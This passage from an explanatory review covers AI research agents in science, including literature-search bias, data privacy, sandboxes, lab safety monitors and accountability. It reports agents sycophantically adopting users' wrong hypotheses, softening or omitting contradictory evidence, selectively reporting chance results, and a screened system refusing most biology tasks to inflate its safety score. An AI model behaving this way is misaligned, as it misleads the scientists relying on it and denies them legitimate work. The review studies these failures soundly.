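| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | no detected effect | no detected effect | no detected effect |

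The models failed in different ways when given the same wrong suggestion. The two GPT models often failed to retrieve the counter-evidence. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved it but often didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 mostly opened it and still gave more wrong answers.

An instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30 for GLM-5. Under the same instruction, MiniMax M2.5 opened counter-evidence more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points, so a prompt that helps one agent may harm another. The fictional documents were only about 17 words long, and the search tool matched keywords, so a query that repeated the user's suggestion would bring up documents that mentioned it. The effect could be smaller in a real literature search.

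Some of these errors may be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. *Pander Score* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as a model's support for a claim moving toward the user's apparent stance by more than any new evidence from the user justifies. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which a simple statement of opinion led models from seven families to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. In Xiao and Yu's test, a model might also have treated the user as a trustworthy source, which is sometimes reasonable. Either way, a scientist can ask a neutral question, or run the search again with the opposite hypothesis and compare the two lists of papers.

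### Papers the search never reaches

An agent can miss evidence for reasons unrelated to anyone's hypothesis. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested five AI tools against a published review of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The best tool found 42 of the articles, and all five combined found 57. Together, they found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

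Lack of access explained much of the shortfall. When the researchers logged in to a university library, one coding agent found 82 articles instead of 42, and another found 79 instead of 15. Before login, the second agent had found none of the 11 articles in American Meteorological Society journals, which are free to read a year after publication, because the society's website blocked the agent.

Gaps like these can easily favour one side. If early studies of a treatment were discouraging and later ones were positive, a search that favours recent papers will overstate the support for it. The researchers recommend checking whether older articles or particular publishers' journals are missing from the results.

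The order of search results also matters. Xiao and Yu swapped two documents on the first page so that the one supporting the wrong answer came first. This clearly increased the share of wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by between eight and 66 percentage points. When models received all the evidence in full, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. But in *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), reversing the order of correct and contradictory biomedical documents changed the answers of six open-weight models, even though they didn't have to search.

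The documents an agent finds early also influence what it searches for next. Xiao and colleagues ran an agent twice from the same first query, once with supporting documents ranked first and once with opposing ones first. By the fourth search, the two runs had produced different queries in 64% of cases and opened a different sequence of documents in 75%. An agent that starts with supporting papers may search for more like them and stop before it reaches a contradicting one.

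### Contradictions in the summary

Agents can also leave out evidence they have found. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems medical questions that had already been answered by Cochrane reviews, systematic reviews that many researchers regard as the gold standard in medicine. The team blocked access to the reviews and compared the systems' conclusions with the reviewers', fact by fact. The eight systems in the main test missed 55% to 85% of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions. Depending on the system, 45% to 84% of answers included at least one statement that contradicted the review.

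The best of the eight scored 0.337 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines correctness and coverage. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and the reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95. The team examined 20 logs and found synthesis failures, such as overstating the certainty of weak evidence, in 18 of them, but search or selection failures in only six. That suggests retrieval is the smaller problem, although a misused paper is easier to spot in a log than a paper that never appears there.

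A model may also favour the answer researchers in a field would expect. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, wrote logic puzzles in which one answer satisfied more of the constraints and another better fitted biological expectations. When the constraints were stated directly, Claude Opus 5 chose the better-supported answer in 96% of cases. When the same constraints appeared as laboratory reports, it often chose the expected one. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no significant change. In Xiao and Yu's test, a user's wrong suggestion misled Sol but not Opus 5, so resistance to one kind of bias is weak evidence of resistance to another.

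*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several deep research tools, which search the web and write long reports, with leading questions on debated topics. The reports were one-sided for 54.7% of questions with GPT-5 and 94.8% with Microsoft's Copilot. The audit counted a report as one-sided only if it had no statements for one side of the debate. That rule would count a report with nine supporting studies and one contradicting study as balanced, and a report that correctly described unanimous evidence as one-sided.

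Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, examined how LLMs write about other people's work. They took 1,746 papers from 2025 conferences on language technology, removed the sentences containing citations and had six LLMs write replacements. Another LLM judged whether each sentence supported the cited work, contrasted with it or only mentioned it. Contrasting sentences made up 19% of those written by humans and 11% to 17% of those written by the models. The models turned between 12.5% and 31% of the humans' contrasting sentences into supporting ones and rarely did the reverse. Giving one of the models, GPT-5.1, live web search hardly changed the pattern.

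The comparison put the models at a disadvantage. The human authors knew their whole paper, while the models had only its title, the section heading and one sentence on either side of the gap. "Contrasting" also covered rival methods that a paper improves upon, so losing a contrast doesn't always mean omitting a contradictory finding. The study is stronger evidence that LLMs soften criticism than that they omit inconvenient results. It also covers only one field.

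### The hypotheses models propose

Bias can enter before any search, through the hypotheses an agent proposes to test. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of such proposals. The team collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. An LLM extracted the research puzzle, the background and the authors' own hypotheses from each paper. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Each paper's authors received five of these to rate on how novel, feasible and probably true they were, and on how willing they would be to adopt them. The study received 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

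The models rarely proposed null hypotheses, which predict no effect, difference or relationship. Scientists also proposed few, but every model, including two deep research systems, proposed fewer. Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn from a literature with few null results, because scientists often leave them unpublished. It seems plausible that an agent that seldom considers "the reading programme has no effect" will also be less likely to look for the eight studies that found none, but this experiment didn't test literature searches.

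The 19 non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through a problem at length, proposed similar ideas. A laboratory that asks several of these models for independent suggestions may get the same one in different words. The five reasoning models proposed more varied ideas, but the comparison between them and human scientists was inconclusive.

The scientists were also biased toward ideas that resembled their own. They rated these ideas as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel, and were more willing to adopt them even after the analysis controlled for those ratings. Part of this preference may reflect good reasons, not captured by the questionnaire, for choosing their original hypotheses. Still, asking a scientist to pick the best of an agent's ideas won't necessarily remove bias, and may add some.

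Automated judges were a poor substitute for the scientists. Three LLMs rated the same ideas, and their correlation with the experts' ratings never exceeded 0.35 on any measure, which accounts for at most about 12% of the variation in the experts' ratings. Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge could do. In a separate set of conference reviews, two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time.

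The 26 models included GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but none of Anthropic's Claude models. Newer models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5, may not produce the same results. The finding about narrow ideas may be the most outdated, since the reasoning models in the study already did better. However, even those models proposed too few null hypotheses.

### Published papers since ChatGPT

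Bao and colleagues also claim more broadly that AI use has suppressed null findings in the published literature. They analysed nearly 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with no null claims had been falling, but it rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It rose more in medicine, where AI use is higher.

This evidence is much weaker than the survey. A change that follows ChatGPT's release may have other causes, such as shifts in what researchers study or what journals accept, and a comparison of two fields can't rule those out. The researchers identified AI use from titles and abstracts, so they could detect papers about AI or with AI methods, but not undisclosed use of ChatGPT to draft an abstract. Their software also recognised null claims by their wording, so if LLMs phrase null results differently, some of the apparent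 decline could be a change of style.

The researchers added a simulation in which heavy AI use reduces a field's knowledge. Because they assumed that AI suppresses null results, the simulation can't show that it does. Stronger evidence would come from comparing similar papers whose authors are known to have used or avoided LLMs, and checking whether the abstracts omit null results from the studies.

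### Whether human reviewers do better

People are selective too. In the citation study by Liu and colleagues, human authors cited themselves or direct collaborators in 7% to 10% of cases, and more often when the citation was supportive. For the models, the figure was at most 1.6%, but they favoured famous papers, especially in supporting citations. *DeepFact* (2026) points to documented failures in human literature reviews and criticises benchmarks that treat expert judgement as infallible. A researcher who reads only the ten papers that colleagues recommend might end up with the same nine-to-one split as the agent.

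Human reviewers miss papers too, but reviewers with different training and different friends tend to miss different ones, so a second reviewer can often fill the gaps. If thousands of scientists use the same agent, many of them may miss the same papers.

None of these studies directly compares how much contradictory evidence people and agents find. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent human baseline. Al Kalbani and colleagues used a human review as the answer key, so a tool could not get credit for finding a relevant article that the reviewers had missed.

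A fair comparison would give people and agents the same question, databases, library access and cut-off date, and record the time each group spent. The people should include researchers writing an ordinary background section as well as specialists in systematic reviews. A separate team would compile the answer key from its own exhaustive search and everything either group found. Half the people and half the agents should receive a favoured hypothesis at the start, because people may also search differently when they hope for a particular answer.

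The scoring, and that of any benchmark for contradictory evidence, should count supporting and contradicting studies separately. A reviewer who finds six of the 12 supporting studies and four of the eight contradicting ones has missed as many papers as the agent in the example, so a score based only on the number of papers found would rate the two equally. But the reviewer has found half of each group and would correctly report 60% support.

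## Protecting data, participants and laboratories

An agent that finds all the evidence and analyses it correctly can still do harm. It may send patients' records to a company the patients have never heard of, overwrite the only copy of a dataset, or heat a reaction past a safe temperature. According to Ai2, researchers need assurance that an agent protects participants' privacy, uses only the files they authorised, and stays within limits on temperature and toxic materials. These safeguards have to work before the agent acts, because scientists can't recall a leaked medical record or undo a burn.

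### What participants agreed to

People who join a study usually sign a consent form that explains what the researchers will do with their information and who will see it. Before recruitment begins, an ethics committee checks that the plan fits those promises and that the risks are acceptable. Researchers are still bound by those promises when they start using a new tool.

Suppose a sociologist interviews 40 people who left violent partners, and the consent form says that only the research team will read the transcripts. The sociologist then uploads the transcripts to a commercial chatbot to sort them by theme, which gives the company that runs the model a copy. Depending on its terms, the company may delete the copy within minutes or keep it for weeks, and it may train on it. The upload breaks the promise either way, because the company isn't part of the research team. If the form had mentioned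 an outside company working under contract, the same upload might have been acceptable.

Removing names from a transcript may not be enough to hide a participant's identity. Suppose a transcript shows that the speaker is a 43-year-old woman who works as a dentist in a town of 20,000 people. If the residents are spread evenly over 80 years of age, about 125 of them are 43-year-old women. If one woman in 1,000 is a dentist, there is an 88% chance that nobody else in town fits the description, so a neighbour could identify her.

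In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation covers most of the personal data that researchers handle. It gives extra protection to data about health, genetics and political opinions. If a university has an outside company process personal data, it needs a contract that binds the company to the university's instructions, and further conditions apply if the data leave the EU. Coded data are still personal data for a university that holds the key linking codes to names.

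### US rules on research data and AI tools

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls access to large collections of human genomic data. Researchers who want access must say who will use the data and sign an agreement. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) reminds researchers that they may not share the data with anyone else without written approval, and that entering the data into a public AI tool counts as sharing. A geneticist who pastes a participant's genetic variants into a public chatbot therefore breaks the agreement, even if nobody at the company looks at them.

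NIH applies similar limits to models that researchers train on the data, because sharing such a model may reveal that data. Researchers need NIH's approval to train a model and may share it only with collaborators who also have approval. They must give it up when the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project. These limits protect participants but make the work harder to reproduce, since most outside scientists can't examine the model and the laboratory eventually has to delete it. NIH presented the rules as interim. Two months later, its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked for ways to reduce leaks while still encouraging innovation.

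The rules do allow some outside computing. Geneticists often measure only part of a genome and estimate the rest by comparison with a reference panel, a step called imputation. NIH lets approved researchers upload data for this purpose to certain secure servers, which encrypt the results and delete the data after seven days. An AI service that worked under similar conditions might also be acceptable, but it would need NIH's approval.

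A draft NIH policy (2025) would extend controls well beyond genomes. It lists 11 types of data that institutions would have to protect in all NIH-supported research. These include health and financial records, individual results from clinical trials, images of the face or head, and locations accurate to within 1,000 metres. Institutions could share such data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and a review had found very low risk, or if federal law or an international agreement required or authorised it. The protection would apply throughout the life of the data, so it would presumably cover the copies and temporary files that an agent makes.

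Under the draft, institutions with data outside the list should consider legal and contractual limits, the risk of re-identification, and sensitive content such as stigmatising traits or illegal behaviour. The dentist's transcript would probably need controls on at least one of these grounds. To provide controlled access as the draft defines it, a repository would have to review each request in advance, verify who is asking, restrict sharing with certain countries and follow a recognised security standard. Registration alone would not be enough. NIH's own repositories would qualify if the security standards that NIH (2025) issued in September applied to them.

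The public could comment on the draft until 18 March 2026, and NIH published the responses in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). In its response, the American Medical Informatics Association, or AMIA (2026), argued for rules based on risk instead of rigid data types. Risk-based rules suit unusual material such as interviews better than a list of data types does, but they are harder to follow and audit. They also depend on the judgement of each institution, and some have few specialists to call on. AMIA also urged NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments, so that researchers could bring a model to the data instead of sending the data out.

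Strict rules have a drawback, because they also determine which studies can go ahead and who can do them. The Aspen Institute's *Building the Future of Science* (2026) is a policy playbook that drew on 47 participants from seven countries. Experts who took part debated how to protect sensitive data while still allowing legitimate use and reuse, and they stressed that any recommendation has to suit the field and country. The NIH rules, for example, don't cover a political scientist whose funding comes from elsewhere, even if the interviews are more dangerous to participants than most medical records.

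### Where the model runs

Scientists who don't study people also want to keep their data private. *From Overload to Insights* describes interviews at European XFEL, a research facility near Hamburg where visiting scientists study matter with X-ray pulses. In January 2026, one of the study's researchers asked three visiting scientists and five staff members what they wanted from an AI assistant. The interviewees emphasised that it must not send data to third parties.

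The team looked for free, open-source tools that can run without reporting back to their developers. That alone does not protect data, because a program on a scientist's own laptop can still send the contents of files to a model in a company's data centre. The most promising tools also supported local models, which run on hardware that the user or institution controls. However, the team's first prototype used a model from OpenAI.

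The second prototype could search the internet, which is another way information can leak. If an agent searches for an unpublished compound's name and the disease it might treat, the search company learns both. A laboratory that wants to keep its data private therefore has to know where the model runs and what the agent can send elsewhere, including search queries.

### An agent with one project folder

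Suppose an educational psychologist asks an agent to analyse a trial of a reading programme. All the agent needs is in one project folder, and the psychologist gives it these permissions:

| Item | May the agent read it? | May the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils' test scores, with codes in place of names | Yes | No |
| Analysis scripts | Yes | Yes, but running them requires approval |
| Tables and charts of results | Yes | Yes |
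| List matching the codes to pupils' names | No | No |

Read permission lets the agent open a file, and write permission lets it alter or delete one. Making the scores read-only prevents the agent from overwriting them by accident, so the original data remain available to anyone repeating the analysis. The psychologist keeps the list of names outside the folder, because the agent can do the whole analysis without it.

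These permissions have little effect if the agent can open every other folder on the computer. An isolated workspace, or sandbox, prevents this by giving the agent's programs access only to the files and functions that the psychologist has supplied. Without one, an agent often has all the permissions of the person who started it, as was the case at European XFEL. The researchers there considered deliberate abuse a minor threat, since the agent couldn't do anything its user couldn't already do. They worried more about users unintentionally causing harm through an agent acting on its own, and suggested a sandbox limited to specific folders and functions.

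A sandbox that leaves out too much is useless for research. The agent at European XFEL came with its own sandbox, which had no access to the facility's data or computing environment, so the team had to force the agent to test its code on the real system. A better workspace for the psychologist would contain only the scores, the scripts and the statistical software.

Making a file inaccessible protects it better than telling an agent to leave it alone. The European XFEL team gave its agent written rules and found that the agent's behaviour varied with the model, the amount of reasoning and the wording of the instructions. The team recommended adding hooks, small programs that run automatically at set points in the agent's work. A hook could, for example, block every attempt to save a file among the original scores, whichever model the psychologist was using. The recommendation is sensible,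 but the team couldn't test it because its tool did not yet support hooks.

Requiring approval before sensitive actions gives the researcher a last chance to stop a mistake, but only if the researcher reads the requests. Too many requests make that unlikely. If an agent takes 200 actions and each request takes 15 seconds to consider, approving them all takes 50 minutes. If 180 of those actions only read files and need no approval, approving the rest takes five minutes. In the first sessions at European XFEL, the agent asked for permission even for harmless reads. The team concluded that requests should focus on editing and running code.

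That rule suits a facility mainly worried about what an agent might do to a shared computing system. It would work poorly for confidential interviews, because when a model on a company's servers reads a transcript, the company receives the text. The psychologist can decide in advance which files the agent may read, and require approval only for running code or sending anything outside the workspace.

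The European XFEL evidence is mainly useful for showing where such controls cause friction. It comes from 13 one-hour sessions with staff members, two of them managers who became co-authors of the study. No visiting scientists tested the system, and the team didn't run it long enough to learn whether approvals prevent accidents. Ai2's researchers also want detailed controls over data access, EconoTimes reports.

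### Temperature, toxic materials and equipment

When an agent controls laboratory equipment, its permissions have to cover temperatures, pressures and quantities as well as files. Some limits are simple, such as the highest temperature a reactor can withstand, but others depend on a combination of settings. Heating a sealed vessel to 120 °C may be safe with one solvent and dangerous with another that boils at 65 °C, because the pressure rises much higher.

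*SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SciSafetyBench, an early benchmark for such problems. The first of its two parts contains 240 risky research tasks, ten for each combination of six fields and four sources of risk. In some tasks the user openly wants to cause harm, and in others the user hides that aim. In the rest, the user means well, but the request could have harmful consequences or is hazardous to carry out.

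The second part tests how agents use equipment. The researchers described 30 scientific tools as functions with adjustable settings, such as the temperature of a chemical reactor, and set rules for which values or combinations would be hazardous. GPT-4o wrote 120 scenarios for using the tools, and human experts reviewed them. An agent then had to choose the settings, and a program checked them against the rules.

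With ordinary users, the agent's tool calls were safe in 52 of 120 scenarios (43.3%). With a monitor that had access to the operating guidelines, the figure was 60 (50.0%). If the two sets of runs are treated as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is −6 to +19 percentage points, so the experiment provides little evidence that the monitor helped ordinary users.

Human evaluators also examined a smaller selection of tasks. They judged 70.6% of the agent's work both safe and accurate without the monitor, and 75.0% with it. Oddly, they judged more of the work both safe and accurate than was safe according to the program. The evaluators may have been more lenient than the written rules, or the tasks they examined may have been easier. A laboratory would need to know which standard a safety score used before relying on it.

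These results are dated because the agent ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. The tests were also text-based simulations, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge may miss sensory details that matter in a real laboratory. For example, an agent that receives only temperature readings would not notice a strange smell or a cracked flask, as a chemist might.

The benchmark's way of writing safety rules has stayed more useful than its scores. If a laboratory can state the safe range for each setting, it can build that range into the equipment's controller, which will reject a dangerous request from any agent. These limits matter even when an agent rarely makes mistakes, because small risks add up over hundreds of choices. A separate cut-off switch that responds to the measured temperature adds protection in case the controller fails or someone has entered the wrong limit.

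Fixed limits are less helpful when nobody knows the safe range, as with a newly made compound whose toxicity is unknown. In such cases, a chemist should approve the procedure before the agent begins, and the laboratory may want to start with very small quantities.

### Research on violence and human rights abuses

Ai2's interviewees disagreed about whether AI systems need more or fewer restrictions. The political scientist worried that limits on topics would obstruct research on political violence or human rights abuses, while others wanted stronger privacy and access protections for sensitive data about study participants.

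The two demands concern different controls. A topic limit governs what a model will discuss and can apply even to public material, such as a published truth commission report with graphic accounts of torture. An access limit governs who or what can read certain data, which may be confidential even when the subject is harmless, as with a participant's food diary.

Some research needs a model with few limits on the topics it will handle and strict limits on access to the data. Suppose the political scientist has interviewed witnesses to killings by the police. A model that refuses to summarise descriptions of violence is useless for this work. The witnesses could also be in danger if the model sent their interviews to an outside company and the police later obtained them.

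A local model can sometimes meet both demands. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), an advocacy group, promotes local models to human rights defenders. According to its *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter*, anyone with sufficient hardware can download, modify and run open models privately. HRF's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human Rights Defenders* compares choosing an AI tool to the choice activists already make between email and the encrypted messaging app Signal. HRF is campaigning for these tools, but its basic technical point is sound, because a model on a disconnected computer cannot send the interviews to its developer.

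A local model may still refuse some topics because of how its developer trained it, and changing that takes skill. The researcher also becomes responsible for security, including the risk that someone steals the laptop. A university could instead run a suitable model on its own protected servers and give access only to the research team.

Companies that host models could loosen topic limits for researchers whose institutions vouch for them, much as NIH gives named researchers access to genomic data. But this may conflict with keeping the witnesses' accounts confidential, because a company that loosens its limits may want to store and review conversations to catch people posing as researchers. As a compromise, the university could keep the records and investigate suspected misuse itself, though the company would have to trust it to do so properly.

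The political scientist was describing what restrictions might do, but not how often models refuse legitimate requests. Such refusals are easy to overlook in a safety evaluation. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave 20 risky biology tasks to a version of their system that screened requests first. It refused 18 and received an average safety score of 4.83 out of 5. Every refusal automatically scored 5, so the two tasks it accepted must have averaged about 3.3. A version without the screening refused nothing and also averaged 3.3, so the screening improved the score almost entirely by refusing tasks.

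Many of those refusals may have been right, because half of the benchmark's biology tasks involve a user who intends harm. But a typical draw of 20 tasks would include about ten from users without harmful intent, and at least eight of those would be among the 18 refusals. Some may have been dangerous enough to refuse anyway, but the score doesn't show how many were tasks that a careful biologist could have carried out safely. If social science were scored in a similar way, a model could do well by refusing to discuss torture with anyone. A fairer evaluation would include harmless requests on the same subjects, such as summarising the truth commission report, and count refusing them as a failure.

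A researcher will notice if a model refuses to summarise the witnesses' accounts, but will find it harder to notice if the summaries leave out the worst violence or describe torture as mistreatment. A political scientist who relied on those summaries could underestimate the abuses, so it would be wise to compare several of the most graphic interviews with the model's summaries before using the rest.

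## Who answers for the work, and what must be recorded

If a published result turns out to be wrong, other scientists will ask its authors what happened. An author who ran the analysis can usually reconstruct it from notes and memory, but one who delegated it to an agent may know only the request and the answer. If nobody can reconstruct the steps in between, the author can't explain or defend the result. Accountability for an agent's work therefore depends on transparency, and the scientists Ai2 interviewed wanted both.

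Gautam, Choi and colleagues observed the same link in their April 2026 think-aloud study, *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*. Fifteen researchers, eleven of them doctoral students, used LLM tools for literature tasks. Nine said that AI could not be responsible for judging whether a claim was valuable, relevant or correct, so that job remained theirs. Nine also objected that they couldn't see where the tools got their material or how they chose it. Seven noticed that the tools sounded equally confident whether or not a clear answer existed, which made it harder to decide what to check.

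All 15 relied on reputation. They trusted a paper more if they knew its authors' earlier work, and otherwise looked at its methods, citation count or journal. Eight rechecked names, dates and citations by hand, sometimes more than once. These habits help with published papers, but an agent's new analysis has no known author, citation count or journal. The participants mostly used search and summary tools, so the study probably understates how hard it is to vouch for an agent that also analyses data.

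### The responsibility gap and the AI guarantor

Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, warn of a responsibility gap, in which something goes wrong and nobody is fully responsible. They argue that a machine can't be accountable because it isn't a moral agent. The people who rely on it may stop paying attention, like drivers who crash while using Tesla's driving assistance. If those people lacked training, didn't know the agent's limitations or couldn't have understood the result, they wouldn't be fully responsible either.

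Some of these excuses are better than others. A scientist who lacked training could have sought it or declined to use the agent, and a university that supplied the agent without training its scientists shares the blame. An excuse is much stronger if nobody could have checked the result, but even then somebody chose to publish it. In many cases, the practical problem may be that several people are partly responsible and each can blame the others.

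Hosseini and colleagues suggest that research teams appoint an AI guarantor, a contributor who takes responsibility for the integrity of AI-assisted work and can be held accountable for it. This establishes who is accountable but doesn't make the work easier to check. A junior statistician named as guarantor and given one afternoon to approve a month of agent work would be blamed for errors they had no time to find.

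*Guidelines needed for the use of AI* concerns applications to the committees that oversee research on people, animals and biological hazards. It argues that people can be held accountable only if they are in charge, so keeping a human in the loop is not enough. By that reasoning, a guarantor would need time to examine the work, access to everything the agent did, and the authority to stop publication.

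### Why agents cannot be authors

Pennock wrote the *Frontiers in Genetics* article on authorship with Resnik and Hosseini, two of the three researchers who proposed the guarantor. In their account, someone is morally responsible for an act only if they caused it, are a moral agent and had a relevant duty. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop caused the damage but isn't a moral agent, though the parent may be responsible for failing to supervise the child. Similarly, an AI research agent can cause harm but isn't a moral agent, and the scientist supervising it may be responsible. Journals also require authors to consent to publication, and an AI agent can't give valid consent because it can't make an informed choice based on values of its own.

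The three researchers acknowledge that the moral agency of AI systems is controversial, and they don't rule out that future systems could be moral agents. But even someone who believed that an agent understood right and wrong could refuse to list it as an author for other reasons. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, points out that an agent has no career or reputation to lose and faces no consequences for an unreliable answer. A developer could withdraw a model that fabricated data, but that is closer to recalling a faulty instrument than to disciplining a colleague.

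A harder problem arises when an agent does nearly everything and the human only reads the draft. The human has contributed too little to be an author, and the agent isn't eligible. Pennock and colleagues say people should contribute more from the start. If it is too late for that, they suggest that someone audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce the experiment, though they consider this less than ideal. An independent audit would be useful anyway, but requiring a contribution for authorship could also encourage people to rewrite a few paragraphs just to qualify.

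Another objection to banning AI authors is that the ban is unenforceable, because nobody can reliably distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. The researchers answer that human ghostwriters were also hard to detect, but that never made ghostwriting acceptable. They also don't think legal status would make agents authors. Corporations have had legal rights in the United States for over 130 years, but patent law still doesn't recognise them as inventors.

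### Oversight, disclosure and misconduct

Pennock and colleagues say that scientists who use an agent are responsible for overseeing it, disclosing what it did and answering for the research after publication. They recommend supervising the agent like a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, expecting mistakes and giving critical feedback throughout the project.

Disclosure should cover substantial and deliberate uses, such as designing an experiment, analysing data or writing text. It should include the system's name, model version and training data, although scientists can rarely find out what a commercial model was trained on. The researchers also suggest giving each agent a tracking identifier, so that others could check whether a system is associated with a particular kind of error. That would be difficult if the developer kept updating the system under the same name.

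Answering for the work includes responding to questions, sharing data and code, correcting or retracting the paper, and facing allegations of misconduct. If an agent fabricates data, the human scientist is morally responsible and may be legally liable. The researchers recognise that this will seem harsh, since institutions don't usually hold the head of a laboratory fully responsible for a student's misconduct. But they consider the alternative, that nobody is responsible, indefensible.

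US federal regulations allow a finding of research misconduct when someone acted recklessly, even without intending to deceive. Pennock and colleagues argue that using AI in research without reviewing its output is reckless, but they want clearer guidance on the difference between recklessness and negligence. A scientist who published an agent's table of 5,000 values without looking at any would probably count as reckless, while one who carefully checked 149 random values and missed a scattered error should not. A scientist who checked ten is a much less clear case.

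### Work that nobody can read in full

An agent that takes an action every 20 seconds for three days would log 12,960 actions. A person reading the log at ten seconds per action would need 36 hours, or most of a working week.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the research team acknowledges that its agents completed runs faster than it could review them. The team also cites ScientistTwo, whose builders used it to generate 86 papers and assessed them mainly with AI reviewers. Human reviewers read only 33. In the experiment with 936 agents, the 35 human laboratories had an average of 27 studies each to answer for after twelve weeks.

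Mo expects the gap to grow quickly. If agents' capabilities keep doubling every four to seven months and people's capacity to check stays constant, the gap would widen by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. The calculation is crude because it extrapolates from the length of tasks agents can complete rather than the amount of work that needs checking, and it assumes that better agents won't help with the checking.

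A scientist can answer for work without reading all of it. The head of a large laboratory doesn't watch every measurement, but can question the student who made it, look at the notebook and ask for a repeat. Unlike the student, an agent has no reputation to protect, so the scientist needs a record detailed enough to examine any step when someone challenges the result.

Mo narrows the task further by drawing on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who distinguished how scientists discover an idea from how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, but chemists accepted it because of the evidence. By the same reasoning, a scientist doesn't need to know how an agent came up with a hypothesis, only whether the evidence supports it.

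That works less well for statistical results, because the number of attempts affects the strength of the evidence. Suppose an agent tests 20 useless treatments, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look successful. A paper that reports only that one will seem convincing. Mo cites a study in which Luo and colleagues found this kind of selective reporting, along with three other faults, in two open-source systems. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* describes the same four faults. Readers could easily overlook them in the finished paper, and detecting them required the logs and code.

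Mo proposes running automated checks on everything, having people inspect random samples and flagged items, and reserving full human review for high-stakes claims. An agent would also have to stop for review at certain points, such as before moving from exploration to testing a hypothesis, or when its confidence fell below a set level. The confidence rule is the weakest part of this plan if an agent can sound confident when it is wrong, as the tools in the think-aloud study did, whereas stopping at fixed stages doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

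In *TRACE*, Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026) instead propose slowing the work to the pace of human attention. Their software divides a project into bounded units and marks each as unaccepted until someone accepts it. A person may delegate that decision to an agent that didn't produce the work, but remains accountable for it. The method draws on 617 papers about how software teams and security researchers work. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite have used it in their own projects and plan a pilot study, but don't claim that it improves research.

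Better records would probably not satisfy Hogg (2026). *Agentic research is oxymoronic*, a comment in *Nature Astronomy*, argues that using LLM agents removes human interpretation of scientific results and will lead to substantial distrust in the literature. The criticism is fair when a scientist signs off on whatever the agent concludes, but it is weaker when the agent processes telescope images and the astronomer still works out what they mean.

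Some results may be impossible for any person to check. Hosseini and colleagues mention models whose equations are too complex for people to understand, and suggest that scientists might label such knowledge provisional, as they do with preprints. This label seems more honest than asking a guarantor to vouch for the results.

### What an action record contains

An action record is a log of what an agent read, ran and changed. The table shows what it might contain for the educational psychologist's trial of a reading programme.

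| Entry | Example from the trial | What a colleague could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Sources opened | Two papers on handling missing test scores, and a third that the agent found but didn't open | Whether the agent passed over relevant evidence |
| Files read | Pupils' scores, in the version saved on 3 March | Which data the agent used, and whether it stayed within its authorised scope |
| Code run | Versions 6 and 7 of the analysis script, with their output and error messages | Whether the code reproduces the result |
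| Model and instructions | Model name and version, date of use, settings and prompts | Whether a later difference might come from a changed model |
| Changes of plan | Dropped 18 pupils instead of estimating their missing scores | Whether the agent did the planned analysis |
| Human approvals | The psychologist accepted the results table on Tuesday at 9:05 | Who decided what, and when |

Suppose the published paper reports that the programme raised comprehension by 4.2 points among 412 pupils. A reader notices that 430 pupils took part and asks about the other 18. The psychologist looks up the 4.2 in the record and finds that it came from version 7 of the script. Version 6 had followed the plan to estimate missing scores statistically, but it crashed because a software package was missing. The agent then wrote version 7, which left out the 18 pupils who had missed the final test. The psychologist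 accepted the table the next morning, but the record contains no approval for the change.

The agent calculated the number correctly but used the wrong method. If weaker readers in the programme were more likely to miss the test, leaving them out made the programme look better than it was. The psychologist has to run the planned analysis and correct the paper. A search for everything else that used version 7 finds a chart and a sentence in the abstract that also need correcting. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite recommend keeping an error marked as open until someone has checked that the correction worked throughout the project. Their software also lets researchers check whether they have corrected the instruction behind the error, so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

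Being able to search the record of agents' actions matters more when several agents work together. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites the observation that one agent's output becomes another's input, so an error can spread through the later steps. It adds that older methods of tracking data don't connect an agent's prompts and decisions to their results. In one newer system, a scientist asks a question in ordinary language and an LLM turns it into a search of the record, which could make a log of thousands of actions much easier to use.

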